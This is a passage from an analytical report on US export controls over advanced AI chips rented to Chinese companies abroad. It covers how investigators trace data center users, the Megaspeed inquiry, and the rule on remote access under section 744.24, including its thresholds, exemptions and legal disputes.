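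It is unclear whether this language is the full Remote Access Security Act or something narrower. If it covers only overseas data centers, Chinese companies could still rent chips in the United States. Congress had not passed the defense bill as of December 7. If the final version omits remote access and the Senate does not pass the House bill separately, both stand-alone bills will expire with the current Congress on January 3, 2027.

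## How investigators find out who uses a data center

Investigators have to find out where the chips are and whose work runs on them. Most of the steps in buying, shipping and installing a server produce paperwork that a government can obtain. When a company rents access to the server, however, usually only the provider and its customer have the contract, payment records and login records.

The answers to the two questions also had different legal implications. Unlicensed Blackwell chips in China almost certainly mean a violation, but a Chinese company using chips in Malaysia in the summer of 2026 was usually renting them lawfully. To make a case against a rental, agents needed further proof, such as evidence that the provider was Chinese-owned or knew the work was for military intelligence. BIS's reported review involved both questions.

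Two BIS offices conduct most of these investigations, according to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Special agents in the Office of Export Enforcement investigate suspected violations. Analysts in the Office of Enforcement Analysis search public records, intelligence and confidential government data for suspicious buyers. They also conduct end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that a buyer still has the goods and uses them as promised.

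### Where the chips are

Investigators can start with customs records of imports, which normally list the importer, a description of the goods, their value and the date. With enough entries, analysts can follow servers from a factory to a port in Malaysia. The New York Times used shipping records this way to trace billions of dollars of Aivres exports. Customs records usually don't show where a server goes after the port, because moving it within the country creates no new entry. Descriptions can also be vague or false, and an entry for a complete server may not list the chips inside it.

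The seller's records can fill some of these gaps. A manufacturer knows the model and serial number of each product and who bought it, and a later warranty claim may show who has it now. BIS can demand such records from American companies. But Nvidia sells much of its hardware through server makers, so its sales records may not show the final buyer. Megaspeed, for example, bought through Aivres. In such cases, investigators need records from every company in the chain.

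An inspector on site can count the racks and compare serial numbers with the invoices. This is the best evidence of where chips are, but it covers only that day and the rooms the inspector sees. American agents have no police powers in Malaysia or Thailand, so they need the host government's consent.

Inspectors' findings can be ambiguous. In late 2024, BIS officials visited Megaspeed's site in Malaysia and found Nvidia servers in sealed shipping crates when they should have been running, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant*. The article suggests that someone may have planned to send them elsewhere, presumably to China, but new servers also stay in crates while a building waits for power or cooling. A second visit a few months later could have helped show which explanation was right.

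Investigators often learn more by comparing two kinds of records. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported tens of thousands more chips than Nvidia saw when it checked the company's data centers, according to a summary in Ben's Bites' *Sources reveal inconsistencies in Megaspeed's chip inventory*. Neither the import records nor Nvidia's checks would have revealed this discrepancy alone. It doesn't prove smuggling, because the missing chips could have been in storage or in a building Nvidia did not visit, but Megaspeed should have been able to account for them.

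Another approach is to check a chip's location over the network. In one common design, each chip contains a secret cryptographic key. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with its key and returns. The signature identifies the chip, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a server in Singapore receives the reply 2 milliseconds after sending the number, the signal has covered at most 400 kilometers there and back. The chip must be within 200 kilometers of Singapore, so it can't be in China.

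A slow reply proves much less. If a reply takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 4,000 kilometers away, far enough to include Shanghai, but it could also be across the street on a congested network. A chip that is switched off does not reply at all. The method is therefore good at confirming that chips are where they should be, but a slow or missing reply is only a reason to investigate further.

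The Chip Security Act would require some form of location tracking. In July 2025, Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, doubted that companies were ready to build such features into their chips, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025). He expected many false positives, each of which BIS would have to investigate, and thought paperwork and end-use checks were more realistic.

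If the system covered a million chips and wrongly flagged one in a thousand each month, BIS would receive 1,000 false reports a month. But a network fault would tend to affect a whole building at once, so one visit or phone call might resolve hundreds of reports. Because BIS has few inspectors, even an imperfect way of choosing which sites to visit could be useful.

### Whose work runs on them

Company registers are the easiest source of information about the users. They list directors, registered addresses and often shareholders, so an investigator may find that a Singapore customer belongs to a Chinese company. Legally, it matters more whether the data center operator itself has a Chinese parent.

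But a register contains only what companies file. The shareholder may be another company in a place that does not publish owners' names, like the Cayman Islands entity that holds shares in Alibaba's Singapore shell. The person who makes the decisions may not be a director or a shareholder.

Cloud contracts are better evidence because they name the customer, the amount of capacity and the length of the lease, and some reserve particular machines. Bills and bank records show whether the customer paid. Large advance payments can also reveal who is behind a hardware purchase, as Apex's deposits with Megaspeed did. But the customer named in a contract may resell the capacity or pass it to an affiliate.

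BIS can demand contracts from Oracle, an American company, wherever the data center is. It has much less power over a Malaysian operator with no business in the United States. It can ask the Malaysian authorities for help, or rely on the operator's wish to keep buying American chips, which is a strong incentive if the company rents out nothing else. Sometimes a source leaks the documents. Reporters obtained Megaspeed's internal records, but it is not publicly known whether BIS had them too.

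The operator's technical records normally include accounts, network addresses, login times and how heavily each chip is used. Frequent logins from Beijing would suggest that engineers there are in charge. Thousands of chips running at a constant rate for weeks are probably training a model, whereas the load from answering users' questions rises and falls over the day. But a customer that rents whole servers usually installs its own software, so the operator may not know which model is running.

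People who worked on a project can often provide details that the records leave out, as The Information's sources did about Moonshot's Blackwells. To test the White House's claim about Thailand, agents would first need to know which data center the White House meant. Invoices and serial numbers could then show who had bought the GB300s, and a contract could show whether Moonshot rented them. Technical records might show when Moonshot used them, which would help determine whether any were used to train Kimi K3.

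### What C4ADS found in public records

*Covert Compute*, a study C4ADS published on September 9, 2026, shows how much outsiders can learn without the power to demand records. The group had earlier helped the New York Times identify 12 state-affiliated buyers of restricted Nvidia chips in China (C4ADS, 2024).

Roughly speaking, each of the three kinds of records that C4ADS (2026) combined for the new study (government, trade and corporate) revealed one pathway to China:

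| Pathway | Period | What C4ADS found |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by universities and research institutions | July 2025 to January 2026 | At least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million |
| Diversion through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | 2023 to 2025 | 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million |
| Opaque company ownership | 2022 to 2025 | Megaspeed, with reported imports of $4.6 billion and possible Chinese owners |

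The evidence of university purchases comes from procurement contracts. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, a July 2026 fact sheet from C4ADS, explains that the chips were often part of large orders with many products. The analysts therefore had to find them in the equipment lists. They also examined the suppliers. In one contract, a state institute bought four A100s, an older Nvidia chip, from a company that was not an authorized Nvidia distributor.

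Such a contract is good evidence that a Chinese institution bought restricted chips, but it doesn't show when the chips entered China. Exporting A100s to China has required a license only since 2022, so some of the A100s on sale in 2025 could have arrived legally. Another of the fact sheet's examples is a tender in which the university had not yet chosen a supplier.

The trade data fit diversion better, because they record chips leaving Southeast Asia or India for Hong Kong and China. The average shipment was worth about $268,000. Megaspeed ordered H200 servers at about $243,000 each, so a typical shipment may have been a single server with eight chips. If so, the 50 shipments contained about 400 chips, and the first two pathways together account for fewer than 500. Even if 500 is too low by a factor of ten, C4ADS documented less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling, which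 is 660,000 H100-equivalents.

C4ADS acknowledges that its findings "almost certainly understate the true volume", since it counted only chips that the available documents explicitly mention. The third pathway involves about 300 times as much money as the other two combined, but the evidence of diversion is weaker. The $4.6 billion is the value of hardware that Megaspeed imported into Southeast Asia, not of hardware that went on to China. The study also provides little information about rentals, because procurement and customs records do not show when a Chinese company logs in to a server in Malaysia.

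### The Megaspeed inquiry

US investigators had more power than C4ADS, but after two years they had not publicly established whether Megaspeed diverted any chips. Commerce opened its inquiry in 2024 after monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity, according to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), dated November 16. The statement does not describe the activity.

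Public records already offered reasons to look at Megaspeed. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reports that the company dates from 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud company with ties to state-backed investors, split off its Singapore operation. Megaspeed's corporate filings listed Alice Huang, a businesswoman, as managing director for the first eight months and then dropped her, so an investigator who relied on the list of directors would have missed her. But she also described herself as the chief executive, and the joint statement gives her that title in June 2025. Singapore's government later said she had been one of the company's key controllers, according to a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

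Megaspeed's ownership could decide the case even if no chips were smuggled. If Megaspeed had a Chinese parent company, its suppliers needed licenses for its advanced chips, even if all the chips are still in Malaysia. If Megaspeed obtained the chips lawfully, renting them to Alibaba was probably lawful too.

In May 2025, Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents visited the company with Singaporean law enforcement officials and interviewed Alice Huang. The visit took place in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Megaspeed's largest site was in Malaysia, so the agents probably learned more about the company's management and paperwork than about where its chips were.

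The "no sell" list may not have stopped the purchases. Megaspeed ordered 249 GB300 racks in July 2025, a month after Nvidia's decision. It is unclear whether Aivres delivered them or whether Nvidia's list applied to sales by server makers.

According to the joint statement, the Justice Department took the lead in a criminal investigation after the June visit. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes a less orderly account from the New York Times. In August 2025, Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the agents by email that Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Nvidia permission to contact them about the case. The agents declined a meeting and forwarded the emails to Kessler, who told them to keep strictly following procedure. Some officials thought the contact could taint the investigation. The Justice Department then asked Commerce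 to pause its work.

These accounts all report that the Justice Department took over, but only the Times connects this with Nvidia's emails. The departments said they were correcting inaccurate reporting, but their joint statement doesn't mention the emails or a pause. Prosecutors often take the lead when agents suspect a crime, and they may have requested the pause to protect the case. So the sequence of events alone doesn't show that Nvidia got the inquiry stopped.

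After Nvidia's lawyer called Kessler, the investigators also had to clear any contact with Nvidia through him, according to YAC News' *U.S. officials restricted Nvidia chip-smuggling inquiry after lawyer's call* (2026), which adds that Commerce has not said who gave the order. YAC News is a little-known outlet, so this claim needs better confirmation. If true, the restriction would be serious, because the agents depended on Nvidia for sales records.

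Investigators can identify a data center's users by comparing its ownership and lease records with customer contracts, payments, and account logs. The US Commerce Department can conduct end-use checks abroad to verify where exported chips are, but finding the chips in the declared location doesn't show who is using them remotely. Account and network logs can help, though a customer may rent computing power through a subsidiary or reseller, so investigators may also need to trace who controls and pays for the account. The department can subpoena records, but getting them from a foreign operator may require the operator's cooperation or help from its government.

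Some former officials say the problem went well beyond Megaspeed. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes a CBS News report that dozens of Commerce inquiries into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China came almost to a halt in 2025. The investigators blamed interference by Commerce Secretary Lutnick and others, and began passing cases to the FBI. The joint statement praises Lutnick's department and says that prosecutors have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. These accounts can both be true, because charges in six investigations do not rule out that dozens of other inquiries stalled. House Democrats have asked Lutnick for records on the Megaspeed case, and he is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling,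 insiders say* (2026).

### The Entity List addition

BIS added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List in a rule filed on November 23, 2026 (Revell, 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). The rule cites only a risk of diversion and does not say that any occurred, so the listing is much weaker evidence than a conviction or even an indictment. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and no charges against it were public as of December 1, according to *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026).

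The license requirement now covers spare parts and some software as well as chips, so Megaspeed may find it harder to keep its data centers running. But the listing does not take away the chips the company already has or bar it from renting them out.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) named each company separately, including Megaspeed's Thai unit and Speedmatrix, its Malaysian subsidiary. The suspended rule on subsidiaries would have made some of these separate entries unnecessary, but BIS had just extended the suspension until January 10, 2027, in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). For now, every listing still requires tracing ownership.

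The addition came 17 months after the site visit. Megaspeed had known of the inquiry since June 2025, when agents interviewed its chief executive. This makes it less likely that the measure was delayed to avoid alerting the company, as prosecutors sometimes prefer. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that "Commerce has the pen", and President Trump said of Lutnick, "He might have delayed it", according to Public Trust Tracker. Neither remark explains why a delay would have been necessary.

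### BIS's staff and reach abroad

BIS has 25 enforcement officials overseas and hopes to have 65. These officials deal with every kind of controlled product, not just chips. The New York Times counted 85 large data centers in four Southeast Asian countries alone.

The enforcement branch's budget was $87 million in fiscal year 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*, and grew 40% to $122 million a year later, according to Kessler's testimony. The total budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rose 23% in fiscal year 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The agency had hoped for more. In its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), it proposed $239 million for its defense-related work, about twice the 2024 amount, and called end-use checks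 a critical element of that work. For comparison, Megaspeed's order for 249 GB300 racks was worth more than six times the enforcement branch's annual budget.

Large penalties are a poor measure of how well BIS can trace chips, though officials often cite them as a sign of success. BIS penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, according to Torres Trade Law. The Free Press Journal gives $192 million in criminal and administrative penalties for fiscal year 2025, so the two sources probably use different periods or count different things. Some of the largest recent penalties came from established companies such as Applied Materials and Cadence, which keep good records and can afford to pay. The maximum fine is the greater of about $374,000 and twice the value of the transaction. For the GB300 order, that would be $1.6 billion, which BIS would struggle to collect from a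 Malaysian company with few assets in the United States.

More officers abroad could make more visits, but they would still depend on foreign police, who need American evidence in return. Singapore asked the United States for help with its Megaspeed inquiry in September 2025 and says it received "limited information or assistance", according to Public Trust Tracker. Singapore's police later found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed offenses over suspected false declarations about server purchases, but they warned her for knowingly playing down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, according to The Straits Times. If American agents had evidence about those purchases, sharing it might have helped the Singapore case more than another site visit.

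## The November 2026 rule on remote access

### Drafting and release

The Trump administration began drafting a restriction on rentals around the time of the BIS review. In late August, The Information reported that a small group had been working on one in the preceding weeks. Gear Live, a technology site, advised data center operators in Southeast Asia to watch in September for any draft that Commerce sent to trade groups. It added that an earlier, broader rule never got past that stage.

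On November 12, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the department was finishing the text, citing two people familiar with the process. Commerce was under heavy pressure to act. That week, Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, the former head of Megaspeed, and Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that Commerce was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press report.

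BIS released the rule on Monday, November 16, the day President Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping. It took effect on November 19, when the Federal Register published it. It is an interim final rule, so companies had to comply before they could comment.

The text refers to "Super Intelligence", or SI, and hardly mentions artificial intelligence, because an executive order had directed agencies to use the new term in place of AI. The chips are the same ones BIS had controlled since 2022.

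### Who wrote the rule

In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says that officials at Treasury and at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, directed the work and wrote the rule. This is odd because Treasury administers financial sanctions and neither body normally writes export rules. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

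The statement probably makes no legal difference. BIS issued the rule under its own name, its officials answer questions about it, and companies will apply to BIS for licenses. The statement also does not contradict The Information's report that Commerce was finalizing the rule, since Commerce could have handled the formalities for a text that others had drafted.

BIS did not explain why it named the authors. On the day of the release, Trump acknowledged tension between Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed and suggested that Commerce Secretary Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ABC News. One guess is that Treasury wanted the credit, and another is that Commerce wanted Beijing to know whose idea the rule was.

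The authorship also makes it harder to connect the rule with the August review. If the drafters worked at Treasury and the White House, the findings of BIS agents had to reach them from another department, and no public evidence shows that they did. The press release and the rule's official summary give only general reasons for the restriction, and neither mentions a survey of countries. It would still be surprising if nobody had passed the findings on, because the agents were reportedly mapping rentals while officials drafted the rule. But the drafters could have managed without them, because Congress had been debating rentals since 2024 and newspapers had described some of the largest contracts.

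In *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, Dille (2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang. The scandal may well have sped up the rule's release, but it is a poor explanation for the rule itself, because The Information reported the drafting more than two months before Huang resigned.

### What section 744.24 requires

The restriction on rentals is a new section of the EAR, 744.24. It requires a license to export or reexport advanced chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if the person doing so knows the chips will go into a data center that provides a large amount of computing power to Chinese companies.

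The section covers the advanced chips in entry 3A090 and the computers in entry 4A090. According to Morrison Foerster, it also covers related software and technology, and products that contain the same chips but that BIS lists under other entries, for example because of their encryption. It excludes high-bandwidth memory sold separately. BIS normally exempts a foreign-made product if controlled American parts make up a small enough share of its value, but that exemption doesn't apply here, so a server maker can't avoid the rule by building the chips into a larger foreign machine.

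The party making the transfer, which may be Nvidia, a server maker, a distributor or the data center operator, must get a license if it has "knowledge" of the planned use at the time. "Knowledge" includes awareness that the use is highly probable. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires data centers, foreign chip factories and exporters to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on who owns or controls them.

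Megaspeed's order for 249 GB300 racks matched an agreement with Alibaba's subsidiary Apex. Under the old rules, the server maker Aivres mainly had to know who owned Megaspeed and whether the chips would stay there. Under section 744.24, Aivres would also have to find out whom Megaspeed planned to serve, and Megaspeed would have to find out who owned Apex. In 2009, BIS had told a cloud provider that it did not need to ask about its customers' nationality.

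The rule covers a customer if the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. A summary of the earlier Diffusion Rule by the law firm Perkins Coie, *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, lists 22 D:5 countries, including China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Hong Kong counts as part of China. Because the test depends on headquarters, a company does not avoid it by registering in Singapore or the Cayman Islands. The rule covers Apex because of Alibaba, and it also covers Spring, the Singapore company through which ByteDance rents chips in Norway.

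The new section can apply to a data center anywhere outside the United States. It is aimed at data centers in places like Malaysia and Norway that have customers from arms-embargoed countries. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) incorrectly summarizes the rule as restricting sales to data centers "in arms-embargoed nations", but chips for data centers in those countries already needed a license.

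The test also covers intermediaries. It applies to "direct or indirect access", so a provider can't avoid it by leasing to a Malaysian reseller that it knows will pass the capacity to Tencent. It also applies to computing power provided "to or for" such a company. The word "for" seems to cover a provider that runs the training itself and sends its Chinese customer the finished model.

BIS will decide applications case by case. This is more lenient than the presumption of denial it adopted in 2023 for Chinese-owned companies buying chips abroad. If BIS applies both policies as written, Alibaba has a better chance of renting a cluster of GB300s in Norway than of buying one there.

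### Recommendation systems

The license requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", which choose the videos a user sees next or the products an online shop displays. BIS reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security as the models it wants to restrict.

This exemption could be large for ByteDance and Alibaba. TikTok's main product is a recommendation system, and Alibaba needs one for its shops. It is not publicly known how much of their rented capacity they use for recommendations.

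The exemption will also be hard to police. The same GB300s can run a recommendation system or train a language model. If a customer switches from the first to the second, the operator needs a license for the new use, but it may not notice the change if the customer runs its own software. Operators will probably ask customers to promise in the contract that they will use the chips only for recommendations. This promise helps an operator argue that it did not know about a switch, until there are signs that the customer is breaking the promise.

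### The threshold in chips

Section 744.24 applies only above an aggregate TPP of 12 million. An H100 has a TPP (speed times bit length) of 15,832, so the threshold works out to:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

An operator could therefore rent up to 757 H100s to Chinese customers without a license under this section. Perkins Coie equates 790 million TPP with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 TPP per chip, which would give a similar limit of 759.

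A GB300 has a TPP of 60,000:

12,000,000 ÷ 60,000 = 200

The rule applies to amounts greater than 12 million, so it allows up to 200 GB300s, or 50 servers with four chips each. An operator that rents out only full racks of 72 has to stop at two, or 144 chips, because a third would bring the total to 216.

The table applies these numbers to the earlier hypothetical training run, which needed 10^25 operations and would take 30 days on 36 racks of GB300s. It again assumes 8-bit training at 30% of peak speed.

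| Cluster | Aggregate TPP | Time for the training run |
|---|---|---|
| 36 racks of GB300s (2,592 chips) | 155.5 million | 30 days |
| 757 H100s | 11.98 million | 258 days |
| 200 GB300s | 12 million | 386 days |
| Two racks of GB300s (144 chips) | 8.64 million | 536 days |

The older chips finish sooner because a GB300's TPP, which is based on 4-bit numbers, is almost four times an H100's, but the GB300 is only about two and a half times as fast in 8-bit training. So a Chinese company that wants to train a model and stay below the threshold is better off renting H100s or H200s. The GB300 regains its advantage if the company can use 4-bit numbers, as many companies do when they run a finished model.

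Either way, the threshold is far too low for a company that wants to keep up with the best models. A training run of 10^25 operations is not especially large, and few developers would wait most of a year for one to finish. A company under the threshold could still run small experiments, fine-tune models, and serve a modest number of users.

Almost all the rentals that reporters have described exceed the limit. The 249 racks in the Megaspeed records have an aggregate TPP of almost 1.1 billion, about 90 times the limit. Tencent's planned 6,000 GB300s in Indonesia would reach 30 times the limit. Even INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up with about 2,300 Blackwells, would need a provider licensed for at least seven times the limit.

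### Linked data centers

BIS adds together the computing power in "linked data centers" to prevent operators from staying below the threshold by dividing a large cluster among several buildings. Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. An operator that rents two racks to Chinese customers at each of three linked sites needs a license, because the total is 25.9 million TPP. If the same sites worked independently, each would be under the limit.

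A Chinese company could still rent 200 GB300s from each of 13 unrelated operators, which would give it about as many chips as in the 36-rack example. It could use them to answer users' questions, because separate groups of chips can serve separate users. To train one large model, however, it would have to connect the sites so that the chips could exchange results. Moonshot reportedly did something like this with Blackwells in two companies' data centers. Connecting the sites would slow the training, and BIS could argue that it made them linked data centers, even if the customer made the connection and the operators did not know about each other. An operator that was unaware of this would have a good defense.

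It is also unclear how to count capacity in an ordinary cloud, where customers share a pool of machines. Suppose a pool contains 5,000 H100s and its Chinese customers normally use 300 of them. That is well under the limit, but their accounts may let them use many more. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the capacity for customers from Macau and D:5 countries separate from everyone else's, which would at least give the operators a figure they could justify. The firm considers the threshold and the way BIS adds up capacity key subjects for public comments.

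The number of customers could also matter, because the preamble by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes the test in one sentence as access for "an entity" and elsewhere as computing power for "companies". If each customer has its own limit, a data center could serve ten small Chinese companies with 200 GB300s each. If BIS adds their chips together, the operator would reach the limit with the first company. Morrison Foerster's advice to separate the two groups of customers fits the stricter interpretation better, and a cautious operator would follow that advice.

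### Why the rule regulates the chip and not the rental

Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes what many saw as a gap in BIS's authority over remote access, and the House had passed a bill to fill it. With the new section, BIS works around the gap without declaring that renting out a chip is an export. It licenses the movement of the chip, which it clearly may do, and makes the license depend on who will use the chip afterward.

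A Chinese company therefore doesn't need a license to sign a lease, and an operator doesn't need one just to sell computing time. But the operator can't get new chips for that customer unless someone in the supply chain has a license. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule "materially narrows" the earlier exemption for cloud computing without eliminating it entirely. For example, a foreign customer can still use ordinary business software on an American company's server.

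This design works best for chips that have not been delivered yet. Chips already in a data center don't need to be shipped, so BIS instead regulates changes in how they are used. If a data center buys chips for local customers and later starts renting more than the threshold amount to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, even though the chips do not move. The owner, the operator or whoever else makes the change then needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original purchase, so selling the data center does not remove the requirement.

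BIS had used the same idea in its May 2025 guidance, but only where the operator knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Section 744.24 applies even if the model is a commercial chatbot.

### Existing rentals and the 90-day deadline

BIS gives operators that were already renting large clusters to Chinese companies before the rule 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". A change of use does not explain this treatment, because these operators could keep renting out the clusters without receiving, moving or reassigning any chips.

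That penalty is unusual because BIS could normally fine an operator for carrying on without a required license. Here it threatens to restrict what the operator can buy later, most likely because it was unsure whether it could punish an operator for continuing a service it had started lawfully. BIS may also have wanted a threat that works against companies beyond the reach of American courts.

The threat should work against a neocloud that needs each new generation of Nvidia chips to stay in business. It is weaker against an operator that has finished building. Such a company could keep a Chinese customer on its GB300s until the lease runs out and go without the next generation, although it might also have trouble getting spare parts.

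Operators have to obtain the license within the 90 days, and applying is not enough, so some may lose customers because BIS is slow. They also can't put off applying until they see whether BIS softens the rule in response to comments, which are due by January 19, less than a month before the deadline. Suppliers have a separate 30-day grace period for some shipments already on their way, but it does not cover new orders.

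Megaspeed is in a worse position than other operators because BIS put it on the Entity List within a week of the rule taking effect.

### Data centers in the United States

Section 744.24 does not apply to a data center in Texas because it requires a license only for an export, reexport or in-country transfer. Delivering chips from California to Texas is none of these, since an in-country transfer under the EAR happens within a foreign country. The preamble refers to data centers "wherever located", but the license requirement still depends on one of these movements. The official summary accordingly refers to "overseas data centers".

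So Tencent could rent 100,000 chips from an American company in Texas without a license under this section, but the same company would need a license to install the chips for Tencent in Malaysia. Export controls have long had this oddity because BIS regulates what leaves the country, but the new rule makes the difference much larger. The White House could still informally pressure American cloud companies, and other laws may apply if the customer is under sanctions.

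The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS restrict these rentals as well. BIS could then also punish operators abroad for continuing an existing rental, without having to show a change of use.

### Licenses for five countries

BIS paired the restriction on rentals with a broader one on shipments. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. BIS cites the risk of diversion, in which people buy chips in these countries and smuggle them to China. After the confusion over the Diffusion Rule, the new rule also restores the earlier license requirements for three groups of countries that BIS considers sensitive, including D:5, the group that contains China.

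The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the five after consulting the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It may respond by tightening license requirements for those countries, listing companies there or restricting imports from them. Import restrictions would need a different legal basis, because the 2018 Act deals with exports.

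Companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if someone reports the shipments. Stan writes that the American companies file the reports monthly. Morrison Foerster says the exporter, reexporter or transferor files them, and that may be a different company, such as the server maker. The law firm's version is more specific, so suppliers would be unwise to leave the reports to their customers.

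The exemption gives American cloud companies a considerable advantage in Southeast Asia. Oracle can equip a data center in Malaysia for local banks and only has to make sure the reports are submitted, while a Malaysian competitor must wait for a license. The exemption resembles Lutnick's earlier idea of letting allies buy AI chips for data centers run by American companies.

But it applies only to the requirement for the five countries. If Oracle wants new chips in Malaysia for Tencent, section 744.24 still calls for a license. These examples show how the two requirements combine, assuming that the Chinese customer uses more than the threshold amount and does not run a recommendation system:

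| Case | License because of the country? | License under section 744.24? |
|---|---|---|
| New chips for a Thai-owned data center in Bangkok with only Thai customers | Yes | No |
| New chips for the same data center with a Chinese customer | Yes | Yes |
| New chips for an Oracle data center in Malaysia with a Chinese customer | No, if the shipments are reported | Yes |
| New chips for a British-owned data center in Norway with a Chinese customer | No | Yes |
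| Chips already in Norway, reassigned to a Chinese customer | No | Yes, as a change of use |
| Chips in Texas with a Chinese customer | No | No |

In the earlier example, a Thai company rented a single GB300 rack in Bangkok to a Beijing customer. One rack has a TPP of 4.3 million, which is below the threshold, so section 744.24 does not apply. The Thai company would still need a license to import the rack, and BIS could ask who was going to use it, refuse the license, or attach conditions on remote access. In these five countries, BIS can therefore restrict small rentals too, if the chips are new and the operator is not American. Rentals below the threshold are safest for a Chinese company in countries that are not on any of the lists.

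### The end of the Diffusion Rule

The rule also formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had never enforced. This removes the worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, several exceptions to it, and the control on the weights of advanced models. That control therefore does not apply to a Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Norway and downloads the weights.

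According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept two parts of the old rule: a license exception for companies that manufacture advanced chips, and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Section 744.24 depends on that scope, because without it a supplier could have argued that the EAR didn't cover a chip going from a factory in Taiwan to Norway.

The two rules differ most in whom they restrict. Under the Diffusion Rule, a Thai company would have faced a limit on its chips even if all its customers were Thai. Section 744.24 sets no limit for such a company, but it restricts rentals to Chinese customers in every foreign country, including close American allies.

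The rule also affects chip factories, which must presume that certain advanced processors are controlled AI chips unless they can show otherwise. BIS has left them fewer ways to do so when the chip's designer is in a country that needs a license for AI chips. This is meant to keep Chinese companies from having their own AI chips made abroad once they can no longer rent Nvidia's. Designers in Singapore and Malaysia may also find it harder to place orders, because those countries now need licenses too.

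### The dispute over past rentals

In the rule, BIS also makes claims about the legal status of earlier data center projects that Chinese companies used remotely. Morrison Foerster calls the claims "significant but contestable" and advises data center operators and cloud companies to assess their enforcement risk. If an earlier rental involved a transfer that needed a license, the fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and some of these transactions were worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

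There are strong reasons to doubt that ordinary commercial rentals already needed a license. The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 indicated that they did not, and the May 2025 guidance did not cover ordinary commercial models. If such rentals had already been illegal, BIS would hardly have needed section 744.24 or given operators 90 days to get a license.

BIS would have a stronger argument in particular cases. It calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" in the preamble, and those controls already required a license to send chips to Chinese-owned companies abroad. If a Chinese customer chose the hardware, paid for most of it in advance and had exclusive control of it, BIS could say that the customer had in effect received the chips and that the operator was only a front. Some details of Megaspeed's dealings with Apex would fit this argument. The argument would not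 make every rental unlawful, and a company charged on this basis would reply that BIS had told the industry the opposite for 17 years.

### Other legal objections and reactions

The change-of-use provision is probably the easiest part of the rule to attack. An operator could argue that it uses its chips to sell computing power both before and after it takes on a Chinese customer, so neither the end use nor the end user has changed. BIS can answer that the purpose of the computing is part of the use, and that it has long set different rules for the same item depending on its purpose. BIS has a much stronger argument on new shipments, because every license requirement based on end use depends on what happens after the item arrives.

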